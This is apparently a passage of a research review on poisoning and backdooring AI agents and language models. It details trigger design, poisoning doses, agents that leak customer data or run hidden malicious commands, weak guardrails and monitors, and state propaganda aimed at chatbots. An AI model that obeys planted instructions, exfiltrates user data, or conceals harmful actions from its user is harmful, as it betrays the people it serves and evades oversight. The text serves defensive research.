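### Poisoned traces from a supplier

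For tau-Bench, the team used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the teacher and GPT-4o to simulate the customers. They ran 500 retail tasks ten times each and kept only the successful traces, which gave them 4,000 clean samples. To make a poisoned sample, they added a harmless-looking notice to a tool's output and followed it with an action that leaked the customer's details. For WebArena, they started with about 45,000 published observation-action pairs. They copied some of these pairs, put hidden text in each copied page, and replaced the correct action with one that leaked the user's goal.

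On tau-Bench, 100 poisoned samples (2.5%) were enough to make the agent leak data in 97.1% of tasks. With 80 samples the rate was 1.0%, and with 40 it was zero. On WebArena, 454 samples (1%) produced a rate of 99.1%, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect. The rise between 80 and 100 samples on tau-Bench is so abrupt that an attacker who supplies only part of a developer's data would have trouble predicting whether they had included enough poisoned samples.

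Larger student models leaked data more often than the smallest one. When 5% of the tau-Bench data were poisoned, Qwen students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in about 99.7% of tasks, compared with 47.0% for a student with 3 billion. The backdoor also carried over to a different job in the larger of two students. After training on poisoned retail traces, the 7-billion-parameter student leaked data in 82.1% of airline tasks, compared with 1.0% for the 3-billion-parameter student.

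The trigger worked much better as ordinary prose than as a string of random-looking identifiers of the same length. With 5% of the WebArena data poisoned, the success rates were 98.2% for prose and 8.4% for identifiers. This is a problem for anyone who screens data by looking for strange text, because the prose trigger is both easier to learn and less conspicuous.

Poisoned agents completed slightly fewer tasks than clean ones in the team's own figures, although the team states that they completed as many. On tau-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter student completed 41.7% of tasks after clean training and between 35.4% and 39.1% after poisoned training. The smaller student fell from 36.8% to between 29.6% and 34.5%. Chance could explain most of these gaps individually, but the poisoned agents did worse in all six comparisons. A developer would rarely notice the drop, because they could compare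 the poisoned model only with the untrained one. The larger student completed only 22.6% of tasks before training, so the poisoned traces would seem to have worked well.

The team also doesn't report a separate attack rate for tasks without the trigger, so it is unclear how often these agents would leak data in ordinary use, when a tester would be most likely to catch them.

### A released model with a backdoor

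Boisvert and colleagues further trained agents they had already poisoned on clean data, to imitate a developer who downloads a compromised model. On tau-Bench, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after training on as many as 5,000 clean samples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious samples removed.

These backdoors were unusually strong to begin with. Half of the tau-Bench training data and a quarter of the WebArena data had been poisoned, far more than was needed in the experiments with suppliers' traces. A backdoor planted with 100 samples might be easier to remove. The clean data also contained no examples of the model seeing the trigger and behaving properly, unlike the data Souly and colleagues used to almost erase their language-switching backdoor.

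### Misleading the teacher

The team uses the term "environment poisoning" for attacks through planted pages and tool outputs. For tau-Bench, they assumed the attacker controlled one of the teacher's tools, which looked like a compliance logger. Its output contained instructions to send a customer's details elsewhere. For WebArena, they hid instructions in web pages where an agent would see them but a person would not.

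The web traces also had to pass a quality check, but enough of the bad actions got through to poison the dataset. The team followed a published method in which many explorer agents, all running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and assigned different personalities, browse websites. Every four steps, another agent reads a summary and writes a goal that would explain the explorer's actions. A further agent scores how much sense the trace makes as an attempt to reach that goal, and only traces with high scores become training data.

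| | tau-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---:|---:|
| Student | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Training samples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.7% |
| Tasks completed before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The students leaked some data even before training because the test showed them the same instructions that had misled the teacher. The training therefore made them far more likely to obey one particular prompt injection, rather than planting a backdoor with a harmless trigger. The team describes the attack as pairing the instructions with a separate, innocent-looking trigger that could later work alone, but they didn't test that version. In the version they tested, an attacker has to show the agent the full instructions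 again, which gives a filter another chance to spot them.

The experiment also lacks a student trained on clean traces from the same teacher and then shown the instructions. This could matter a lot on WebArena, where the untrained Llama completed 0.6% of tasks. It may sometimes have failed to leak data because it couldn't produce a valid action, and clean training would have fixed that too. The tau-Bench result is more convincing because the student's attack success rate rose almost sixfold while its task success roughly doubled.

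The attack was also easier because the team had given the web agent an extra action that could send data to any address, and because the teachers were models from 2024. Without that action, the agent could not have leaked the goal in this way, although the team notes that an attacker could aim for other actions, such as deleting data or emailing it through an approved service. The team counted the poisoned samples that reached the final dataset but not the instructions that the teacher ignored, so the study doesn't show how many pages an attacker would have to plant to mislead a newer model.

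Developers can train agents to resist planted instructions by showing them examples in which the correct action follows such an instruction. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that starts with clean demonstrations by an expert agent. A language model invents malicious requests that the agent's tools could carry out, and the method inserts them at various points in the demonstrations while keeping the expert's correct actions. The resulting dataset differs from a poisoned one in the action that follows the planted instruction, so a filter that removed every trace with a planted instruction would also discard useful training data.

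### Could poisoned search results do the same?

None of these experiments used search engine results. The planted text was in a tool's output on tau-Bench and in the web pages on WebArena. Search results could plausibly also poison an agent's training, because a search tool returns text to the agent like any other tool. But the attacker in the tau-Bench experiment controlled the tool's whole output, whereas someone who gets a page into search results controls one entry among several.

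The inference assumes that the developer lets the teacher search the live web while recording it, and that the attacker's page ranks well for the teacher's queries. The teacher must then open or read the result and obey it, and the trace must survive the developer's quality checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer records 20,000 searches. The teacher reads the attacker's page after 2% of them and obeys it 40% of the time, and half of the resulting traces pass the checks. The number of poisoned traces is then

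$$20{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80.$$

Eighty samples barely worked on tau-Bench and would have been too few on WebArena. Doubling any one of the rates would give 160, which was more than enough on tau-Bench. The ranking is probably not the hardest part, since some publishers already run campaigns to get chatbots to read their text. It seems less certain that the teacher will follow the planted instructions, which depends on how well the developer has trained it to ignore instructions in what it reads.

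### Screening the traces

The team ran its poisoned datasets through four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of poisoned samples the model caught, and the second is the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail model | Supplier's traces, WebArena | Supplier's traces, tau-Bench | Misled teacher, WebArena | Misled teacher, tau-Bench |
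|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0.0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.4% |

The guardrails were nearly useless against the supplier's traces, where the trigger was harmless prose and the bad action was an ordinary tool call. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean tau-Bench data because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and credit card details. Its 20.8% in the last column may understate how many poisoned traces a developer would remove, since the team counted a detection only if the model flagged the correct turn of the conversation, but deleting every flagged trace would also remove about half of the clean ones.

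AprielGuard did much better on the web traces from the misled teacher, where the planted instructions were visible. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough, because about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples would remain after filtering, and 225 had an effect in the supplier experiment. However, 225 was only the smallest dose with an attack success rate above zero, and they didn't train a student on the filtered data.

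AprielGuard flagged about 860 samples with no false alarms. Reading a few of these samples is more useful than just deleting them all, because a reader would find the planted instructions and could then search the rest of the dataset for similar text or discard everything from the same sites. An attacker could make this harder by varying the wording from page to page. Even so, a guardrail that catches a minority of the poison may be enough to reveal that a source is bad, as a weak classifier can for a Phantom Transfer dataset.

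### Watching the agent at work

A developer can also put a guardrail between the agent and its tools. The team tested two, Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall, each set to end a task whenever it flagged what the agent had read or was about to do. For agents trained on a supplier's heavily poisoned traces, the attack success rate on tau-Bench stayed at 100% with either guardrail. On WebArena, it fell from 100% to 95.2% with Granite Guardian and to 93.9% with LlamaFirewall.

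General-purpose models sometimes did better as judges. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini detected every malicious action and GPT-5 nano detected 89.1%, with no false alarms. The full GPT-5 detected only 29.1%. On tau-Bench, GPT-5 mini detected none of the malicious actions and flagged 89.2% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 detected 23.1% of the malicious actions and flagged 34.3% of the harmless ones.

The team attributes the difference between the two tests to context, because sending data through a tool is not harmful in itself. Context must explain part of the difference, but the judges also had different instructions. The WebArena prompt listed attempts to smuggle data out among the things to look for, and the tau-Bench prompt did not, although data theft was the attack in both tests. Neither prompt included an instruction to check whether the action served the user's request. An agent changing a delivery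 address has no reason to send the customer's details to an unknown server, so a judge that checks this might do considerably better than these results suggest.

The team tested Watch the Weights, one detector that examines the model itself. It subtracts the original model's parameters from those of the fine-tuned model and finds the main directions in which training moved them. It then measures how strongly the model's activations line up with those directions during clean tasks, and flags any later task that falls outside that range. The detector flagged every malicious task on both tests, but it also flagged 97% of the harmless tasks on tau-Bench and 100% of those on WebArena, so its alarms were almost useless for telling the two apart.

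The team attributes the tau-Bench result to the data used to set the detector's normal range, which were mostly general examples of tool use, so genuine airline tasks looked abnormal. This explanation works less well for WebArena, where the team used 10,000 traces from the same set of websites and the detector still flagged everything. A developer would evidently need clean data very close to the agent's actual work.

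### Coding agents

A coding agent can do more damage than a shopping agent because it runs commands on its user's computer. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft security researchers warned in the post *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the people behind the post also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a detailed study of poisoned checkpoints that appeared the same month. The study assumes an attacker who fine-tunes an open model, adds a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version for coding.

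The trigger can be anywhere in the material the agent reads while it works, such as a file or the output of a command. When the agent reads the trigger, it makes a tool call containing a malicious command, which the coding program runs. In one type of poisoned trace, the command destroys the user's files and the task ends. In another, the command runs alongside the real work, and the agent finishes the task and reports only the result the user asked for. The backdoor can work in several coding programs because many accept the same standard format for tool calls, but the attacker can also train it to work in only one.

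Syros and colleagues added copies of poisoned traces with the trigger and the malicious command removed. These copies tie the behaviour more closely to the trigger, as the clean examples do in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, and also reduce false activations.

Fine-tuning on the poisoned traces made the models worse at programming, which might have deterred users. The team therefore briefly trained them with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which restored most or all of the lost ability without removing the backdoor. They tested two open models in three coding programs, with commands that stole information, tampered with the user's system or made it unusable. The highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Some of the backdoored models scored higher on standard coding tests than the clean baseline, so a user who picks a model by its scores could choose a compromised one.

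But the poisoned traces had to include reasoning that openly mentioned the trigger and the command. The models write out their reasoning before they act, and when the team left these mentions out, the attack almost stopped working. Anyone who read the training data would notice the mentions immediately, so this method suits an attacker who publishes a finished model much better than one who publishes a dataset. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before each command runs would also have a good chance of catching the attack.

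Boisvert and colleagues used only fine-tuning on traces. They predicted that reinforcement learning would not remove their backdoors, because the agents still completed their tasks and so would earn the reward. The Kerkoporta result is consistent with this prediction but doesn't confirm it, because the attacker ran the reinforcement learning and could adjust the reward to preserve the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* provides better evidence, since a command-running backdoor planted in pretraining text survived clean reinforcement learning.

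Some coding agents rewrite themselves to improve their scores on a set of programming tasks, and an attacker can exploit this by publishing poisoned tasks. These tasks are designed to draw out insecure code, such as code that omits an access check or returns sensitive data when given a keyword. The attack succeeds if the rewritten agent also writes insecure code for neutral tasks. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) showed in case studies with three such agents that this is feasible. The attacker doesn't need to supply any traces, because the agent generates its own while working on the poisoned tasks.

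### Checking a model and limiting the damage

An attacker can hide malware in a downloaded model's files so that it runs as soon as someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends malware scanning as a first line of defence against this, but a scanner cannot find a backdoor in the model's parameters because the backdoor contains no such code.

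A complete set of clean training data would not prove that a model is safe either. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how someone could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, without poisoning any data. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could identify the abnormal edits. But training changes many more parameters, so a backdoor learned from poisoned traces may be harder to spot in the same way.

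A developer can reduce the harm without finding the backdoor. As Syros and colleagues note, a malicious command can do only what the agent's permissions allow, and coding programs often give the agent the same permissions as its user. Running the agent in an isolated account that contains no passwords, and letting it contact only a short list of approved addresses, would block most of the data theft and remote commands in these experiments. These measures would not stop the agent from deleting the project it is working on, so the developer would also need a backup that the agent can't reach.

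## Campaigns that publish text meant for chatbots and crawlers

In the agent experiments, researchers planted the pages themselves. Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempt to feed text to language models is by the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages.

### The Pravda network

The first detailed account was *Portal Kombat* (2024) by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation. It counted at least 193 sites, none of which produced original content. The sites started with local news from Russia and Ukraine, turned to the occupied parts of Ukraine the day after Russia's invasion, and later targeted Western countries. VIGINUM attributed the network to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network*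 (2026).

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) says the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. That number may be an extrapolation, since Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* cites the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, for a rate of about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.65 million a year. ISD, a think tank, puts the total since 2014 at more than 5.8 million.

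Hardly anyone seems to read these sites. The Decoder reports that one of them gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The English-language site publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes them easy for crawlers to copy. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI." The American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming".

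This evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Any site might publish a sitemap to rank well in search results, and Dougan's remark doesn't show why somebody else built these sites. The network was running before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it probably began with another purpose. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, describes one such purpose, carrying material from sanctioned Russian outlets to readers abroad.

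### NewsGuard's audits

Sadeghi and Blachez work for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim to each chatbot in three ways, for 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in the rest. United24 Media reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles.

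NewsGuard has since run several other audits:

| Audit | Chatbots | Subject | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim, up from 18% a year earlier |
| January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| July 2026, with NPR | 6 | 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter failed to debunk the claim |
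| September 2026 | 7 | US elections | 48.2% cited a partisan site that resembles a local newspaper |

These figures don't form a trend, because the audits covered different subjects and only the first was about Pravda. NewsGuard also tested 11 chatbots on ten claims in May 2026, but its public summary gives no overall rate. Changes to the chatbots explain part of the rise between 2024 and 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that over that period developers had given their chatbots access to the web and made them decline fewer questions, which left more answers in which a falsehood could appear.

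The July 2026 test is the most informative recent one because NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) explains its method and compares chatbots with search engines. Researchers wrote two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise. NPR counted even partly wrong answers as failures. The chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often.

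### Topics with few reliable sources

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's account of Pravda. They objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of prompts, had used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating a claim when they flagged it as disinformation. They proposed that chatbots cite Pravda mainly on topics that reliable sources barely cover, known as data voids.

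In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They ran each prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. All 34 were answers to NewsGuard's prompts or to those based on obscure Pravda stories.

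Almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. It gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in roughly 30% of them, far above the average for all the chatbots. The contrast between obscure and well-known claims therefore depends mostly on how Copilot answered three prompts about well-known claims. Data voids and manipulation can also occur together, although the paper treats them as alternatives, because someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many voids, whether on purpose or not. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything.

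Later tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the topic. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested chatbots on claims with little or no mainstream coverage, such as the false report that Russia had captured the village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of 128 answers. Many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third.

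*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports much lower rates from a much larger test. Their software generated 6,000 questions from Russian propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with a propaganda narrative even when the question was about that narrative, and the rate was lower still for questions based on news. These rates are a better guide to what ordinary users see than GDI's 70%, which comes from questions chosen to be difficult.

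Data voids explain chatbots' falsehoods better than they explain their citations of hostile sources. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by a hostile state appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, and most were openly Russian state media or institutions. Pravda accounted for only 1% of these citations. The language of the question evidently affects which sources an assistant cites even when the answer is factual, as the answers generally were.

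### Found by search or learned in training

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have found the article by searching the web, learned the story in training, or merely accepted the false premise of a leading question.

A working link to a Pravda article is good evidence that the chatbot searched the web, so counting links can't show what a model learned in training. A false claim without a link could still come from training data. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, 21 answers supported a false claim, but only four of them used a Pravda link to do so. Two-thirds of the 21 came from Gemini, which rarely if ever cited Pravda. The study is therefore weak evidence against grooming through training data.

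Repeating the questions with search switched off would help show whether the chatbots had learned the claims in training, but every chatbot in the NPR test had web access, and Alyukov and colleagues used the chatbots' ordinary websites. The date of an event also helps. A model can't have learned about the June shelling in training that ended before June, so a chatbot that repeated the Russian version in July had probably found it online or accepted the question's premise.

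When GDI blocked a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of cases in which a listed site appeared in the results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But Claude agreed with the false claim in 13 cases with the sites blocked and 10 without the block, numbers too small to show a difference. Claude may have found the same claims on unlisted sites.

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) tested the training explanation directly by looking for the articles in training data and then checking whether a model had memorized them. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open base model from Meta, the opening of various articles to see whether it would complete them.

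The model completed a 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. It failed to reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Those articles could still have been in the training data, since models can learn from text they can't reproduce. The test couldn't be applied to Pravda because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

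DFRLab concludes that training data have "already been compromised", which is true of the archive but overstates the evidence on models. Forty thousand pages are 0.002% of one monthly crawl of two billion, and developers filter the archive before using it. DFRLab points out that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in experiments, but those documents taught the model to respond to a rare trigger, whereas Pravda's articles compete with everything else written about Ukraine.

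The strongest evidence that state media can influence models through training concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus derived largely from Common Crawl. They found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with news that the state had scripted or selected. Commercial models completed distinctive phrases from this news 3% to 10% of the time, so it was probably in their training data.

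The team then continued pretraining Llama 2, an older open model, on government-scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had the same effect, but more weakly, so training on more Chinese is unlikely to explain the whole change.

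Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, so it isn't deliberate poisoning. But it shows what a campaign like Pravda would need to imitate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, which means the text had spread widely before crawlers collected it. A developer who removes a list of bad sites would miss most of it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of this multilingual model excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data. That should keep out direct copies, but DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles had cited the network, and Wikipedia is in almost every training corpus.

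None of this shows that Pravda articles in a training set caused a commercial chatbot to repeat a falsehood. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of Russian sources in chatbots, says that limited access to data makes it impossible to judge whether large-scale grooming has worked. The chatbot companies are better placed to find out, because they know what they trained on and which pages their chatbots retrieved. They could also train two small models, one with the network's articles and one without, and compare the answers.

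### Text published to damage models

Some opponents of AI openly publish corrupted text for crawlers to collect. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead crawlers to such text. Futurism reports that the project aims to sabotage models by tricking companies into training on it. Futurism also cites a source who told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

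Algorithmic Sabotage's *Trapping AI* describes another project, which serves nonsense to crawlers that ignore a site's instructions to stay away. The text comes from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word from those that tend to follow the previous ones. A perplexity filter should remove much of this text because it is incoherent. Poison Fountain's text can be harder to filter, although the pass rates in *Anti-AI in the Wild* varied widely between pipelines.

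Those pass rates are the main measured result so far, and they don't show that any model got worse. Unlike a hidden backdoor, these projects are meant to do visible damage, so developers could notice that a model had become less capable, look for the cause and retrain. Website owners may still benefit if crawlers start avoiding their sites, even if no model ever trains on the text.

### Poisoned datasets

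Pravda and Poison Fountain both rely on web pages. None of the investigations described above documents a released dataset that gave a deployed model a hidden behaviour, as in Hollinsworth's attack. The closest real case is the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up from its preference data, but nobody planned it. It also had no trigger, so researchers could find it with ordinary tests.

A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. To confirm one, an investigator would have to notice the behaviour, trace it to a particular dataset, and establish that the developer had trained on that dataset. A backdoor makes the behaviour hard to notice, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's public summaries are too general to help an outsider establish which datasets the companies trained on.

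## Recovering a hidden trait from data or weight changes

A developer who distrusts a dataset seldom knows what might be hidden in it. The screen that Cho and colleagues proposed can only test for stereotypes that somebody has already thought of. Two defences from autumn 2026 are designed to find a trait that nobody has named in advance. SALVE, which Hu and colleagues at Stanford released in September, searches the data and tries to describe the trait in words. A month later, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), from University College London and Spotify, presented STIFLE in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. STIFLE analyses the changes that training makes to a model's parameters.

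### When the developer knows the trait

Simpler remedies are available when a developer already knows the trait. The developer can mask the divergence tokens, leaving them out of the training loss, as Schrodi and colleagues did, but can't find those tokens without knowing the trait. Inoculation prompting also requires this knowledge, because the developer has to ask for the trait in the prompt.

Blank and colleagues instead removed a steering vector. Removing it from the teacher requires knowing the trait prompt and controlling the teacher. They removed it from a trained student by resetting the activations to their original values along the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted them on average.

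Egan and colleagues count this among the methods that require knowledge of the trait. That is only partly true of the student's vector, which comes from comparing the model before and after training, but Blank and colleagues had to measure the trait to pick the layer where the vector worked best. The vector would also contain any useful skill that shifted the activations in the same way. Number lists teach hardly any skill, so this would be a bigger problem with a dataset that somebody wanted to use.

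### Why the teacher's own prompt fits best

SALVE is designed for datasets whose teacher got its trait from a system prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps the student's system prompt fixed and adjusts the parameters until the data become more likely. SALVE keeps the parameters fixed and searches for the system prompt $s$ that makes the data most likely, which is the one with the lowest loss:

$$L(s) = \operatorname{mean}_{x,y}\left[-\log p(y \mid x, s)\right].$$

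Here $x$ is a request and $y$ is the teacher's answer. With unlimited data, the loss has two parts:

$$L(s) = H(\text{teacher}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{model with prompt } s).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are and does not depend on $s$. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities under $s$ are from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero when the probabilities match. The teacher's own prompt makes them match, so no other prompt has a lower loss.

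Suppose an owl-loving teacher continues a list with 3 in 60% of cases and with 8 in the other 40%. The average loss on this data is 0.673 under the teacher's prompt, 0.693 under a prompt that makes the two numbers equally likely, and 0.984 under one that makes the model write 3 in 90% of cases. The prompt that exaggerates the teacher's habit fits the data worse than the one that ignores it.

Hu and colleagues also show that the best prompt is almost certainly unique, since two different prompts practically never give exactly the same probabilities. Their proof assumes that the same model writes and scores the data, that the teacher samples from its full probability distribution, and that nobody filters the answers. Their experiments broke the last two assumptions, because Qwen's default settings exclude unlikely tokens and the researchers removed badly formatted answers. The teacher's prompt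 still had a lower loss than any prompt they recovered.

### From a soft prompt to a sentence

Nobody can test every possible prompt, so SALVE begins with a soft prompt, a set of 128 adjustable vectors that replaces the system prompt's words inside the model. Because the vectors don't have to correspond to real words, gradient descent can tune them to fit the data.

The developer then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt. The model can often put the soft prompt into words, but it may instead produce a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant or repeat the request.

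Beam search makes this step more reliable by building the description one sentence at a time. The program keeps four partial prompts and samples 16 next sentences for each. It measures the loss on 256 training examples with each of the 64 candidates as the system prompt, then keeps the best four for the next round. After up to 12 rounds, it returns the candidate with the lowest loss. The search works because the loss with only the first few sentences predicts the loss with the finished prompt well.

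Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5 teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. They compared it with eight published methods or variants of them. The table shows some of the results.

| Prompt | Loss on the data | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
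| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

SALVE closed about three-quarters of the gap between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's prompt. With the recovered prompts as system prompts, the original model named the target animal in 88% of answers, compared with 98% under the teacher's prompt and 5% under the default.

Seven of the eight other methods never named the animal. OPRO, which has a language model read examples and propose prompts, produced sensible instructions for continuing number lists. It succeeded when the team gave the teacher a visible habit of using only the digits 6 and 7. GBDA fitted the owl and cat lists almost as well as LARGO, but its prompts were gibberish, so a low loss doesn't guarantee a readable prompt.

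LARGO, which other researchers developed to get around models' safety training, also trains a soft prompt and asks the model to describe it. A version of SALVE without beam search, which sampled many complete descriptions and kept the best, also named the animal in 18 runs. So on this task, most of the success comes from having the model describe a soft prompt. The description can be wrong, as when LARGO's best-fitting prompt for the owl data described a love of cats.

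### Data that seem harmless to one student

Two Llama models acquired almost none of their teachers' animal preferences under the standard training recipe, yet the prompts SALVE recovered from the data still reliably named the animals. Hu and colleagues then tried adding 16 random tokens to the student's system prompt, or training only the table that turns tokens into vectors, and either change made the Llama students pick up the preferences.

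This matters for published datasets because developers train in different ways. If one developer fine-tunes a model on a dataset, tests it and finds no hidden trait, that is weak evidence about what the same data would do under another developer's settings.

When the team diluted the Qwen lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same mixing ratio as the student began to prefer it. This is encouraging, but the clean data were also number lists. A real mixture of chat, code and maths would contain many other patterns that the search could describe instead.

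SALVE did much worse when a steering vector, rather than a prompt, gave the teacher its preference. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but another prompt fitted better. The figure of 22 may overstate SALVE's success, because the team counted any mention of the animal. One successful prompt for a teacher that preferred dogs asked for a sentence using the words dog, cat, owner, park and play, which would give a developer little idea of what to look for. Morgulis and Hewitt found that steered teachers pass on traits more reliably than prompted ones, so steering the teacher makes an attack both stronger and harder for SALVE to describe.

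### Selected preference data

SALVE can also search for a prompt that lowers the preference-training loss. Hu and colleagues tried this on the preference pairs they had chosen by Logit-Linear Selection to make student models sycophantic or misaligned. They ran the search on the small model that had scored the pairs and on four unrelated models.

In each of ten trials per recovered prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 read the prompt and made five guesses about how the data would change a model. A second call to Claude judged whether any guess matched the real trait. The prompt's score was the share of trials with a match. Scores averaged 0.62 for sycophancy and 0.74 for misalignment. On randomly chosen pairs, nearly all the scores were zero.

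Results for the same model varied a lot between runs. Five of the 15 sycophancy runs scored 0.1 or less, and one of these recovered a prompt asking for mean replies. But each of the five models had at least one run that scored 0.8 or more, so a developer should run the search several times and compare the results.

Claude sometimes guessed. In one case, SALVE returned an empty prompt from the random pairs, and Claude still predicted sycophancy in four of ten trials. Sycophancy is a natural guess when there is nothing to read, because it is a common fault in language models. The prompts recovered from the misalignment pairs are more convincing, since many openly describe a malevolent AI and no control prompt scored above zero for misalignment.

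LARGO did about as well as SALVE on the sycophancy pairs, with an average of 0.70 at its best setting, but reached only 0.42 on the misalignment pairs. SALVE again did worse without beam search, averaging 0.46 and 0.44.

Another test used harmful training examples written in a cipher the model had already learned. For each of the eight combinations of model and cipher, at least one run recovered a prompt that mentioned something harmful. On models that hadn't learned the cipher, all but one of the recovered prompts were generic. The method can therefore expose some hidden content other than a teacher's preference, if the developer has a model that can decode it.

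### What datasets from one teacher have in common

STIFLE instead compares the effects of several datasets from the same teacher. Suppose a teacher model that prefers owls writes maths solutions, news summaries and lists of colours. Each dataset teaches a different skill, but all three carry the owl preference. A developer could fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each dataset and look for a change that appears equally in all the copies.

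Write $\Delta_j$ for the update from dataset $j$, meaning the fine-tuned parameters minus the original ones. With $m$ datasets, the mean update and the scatter matrix are

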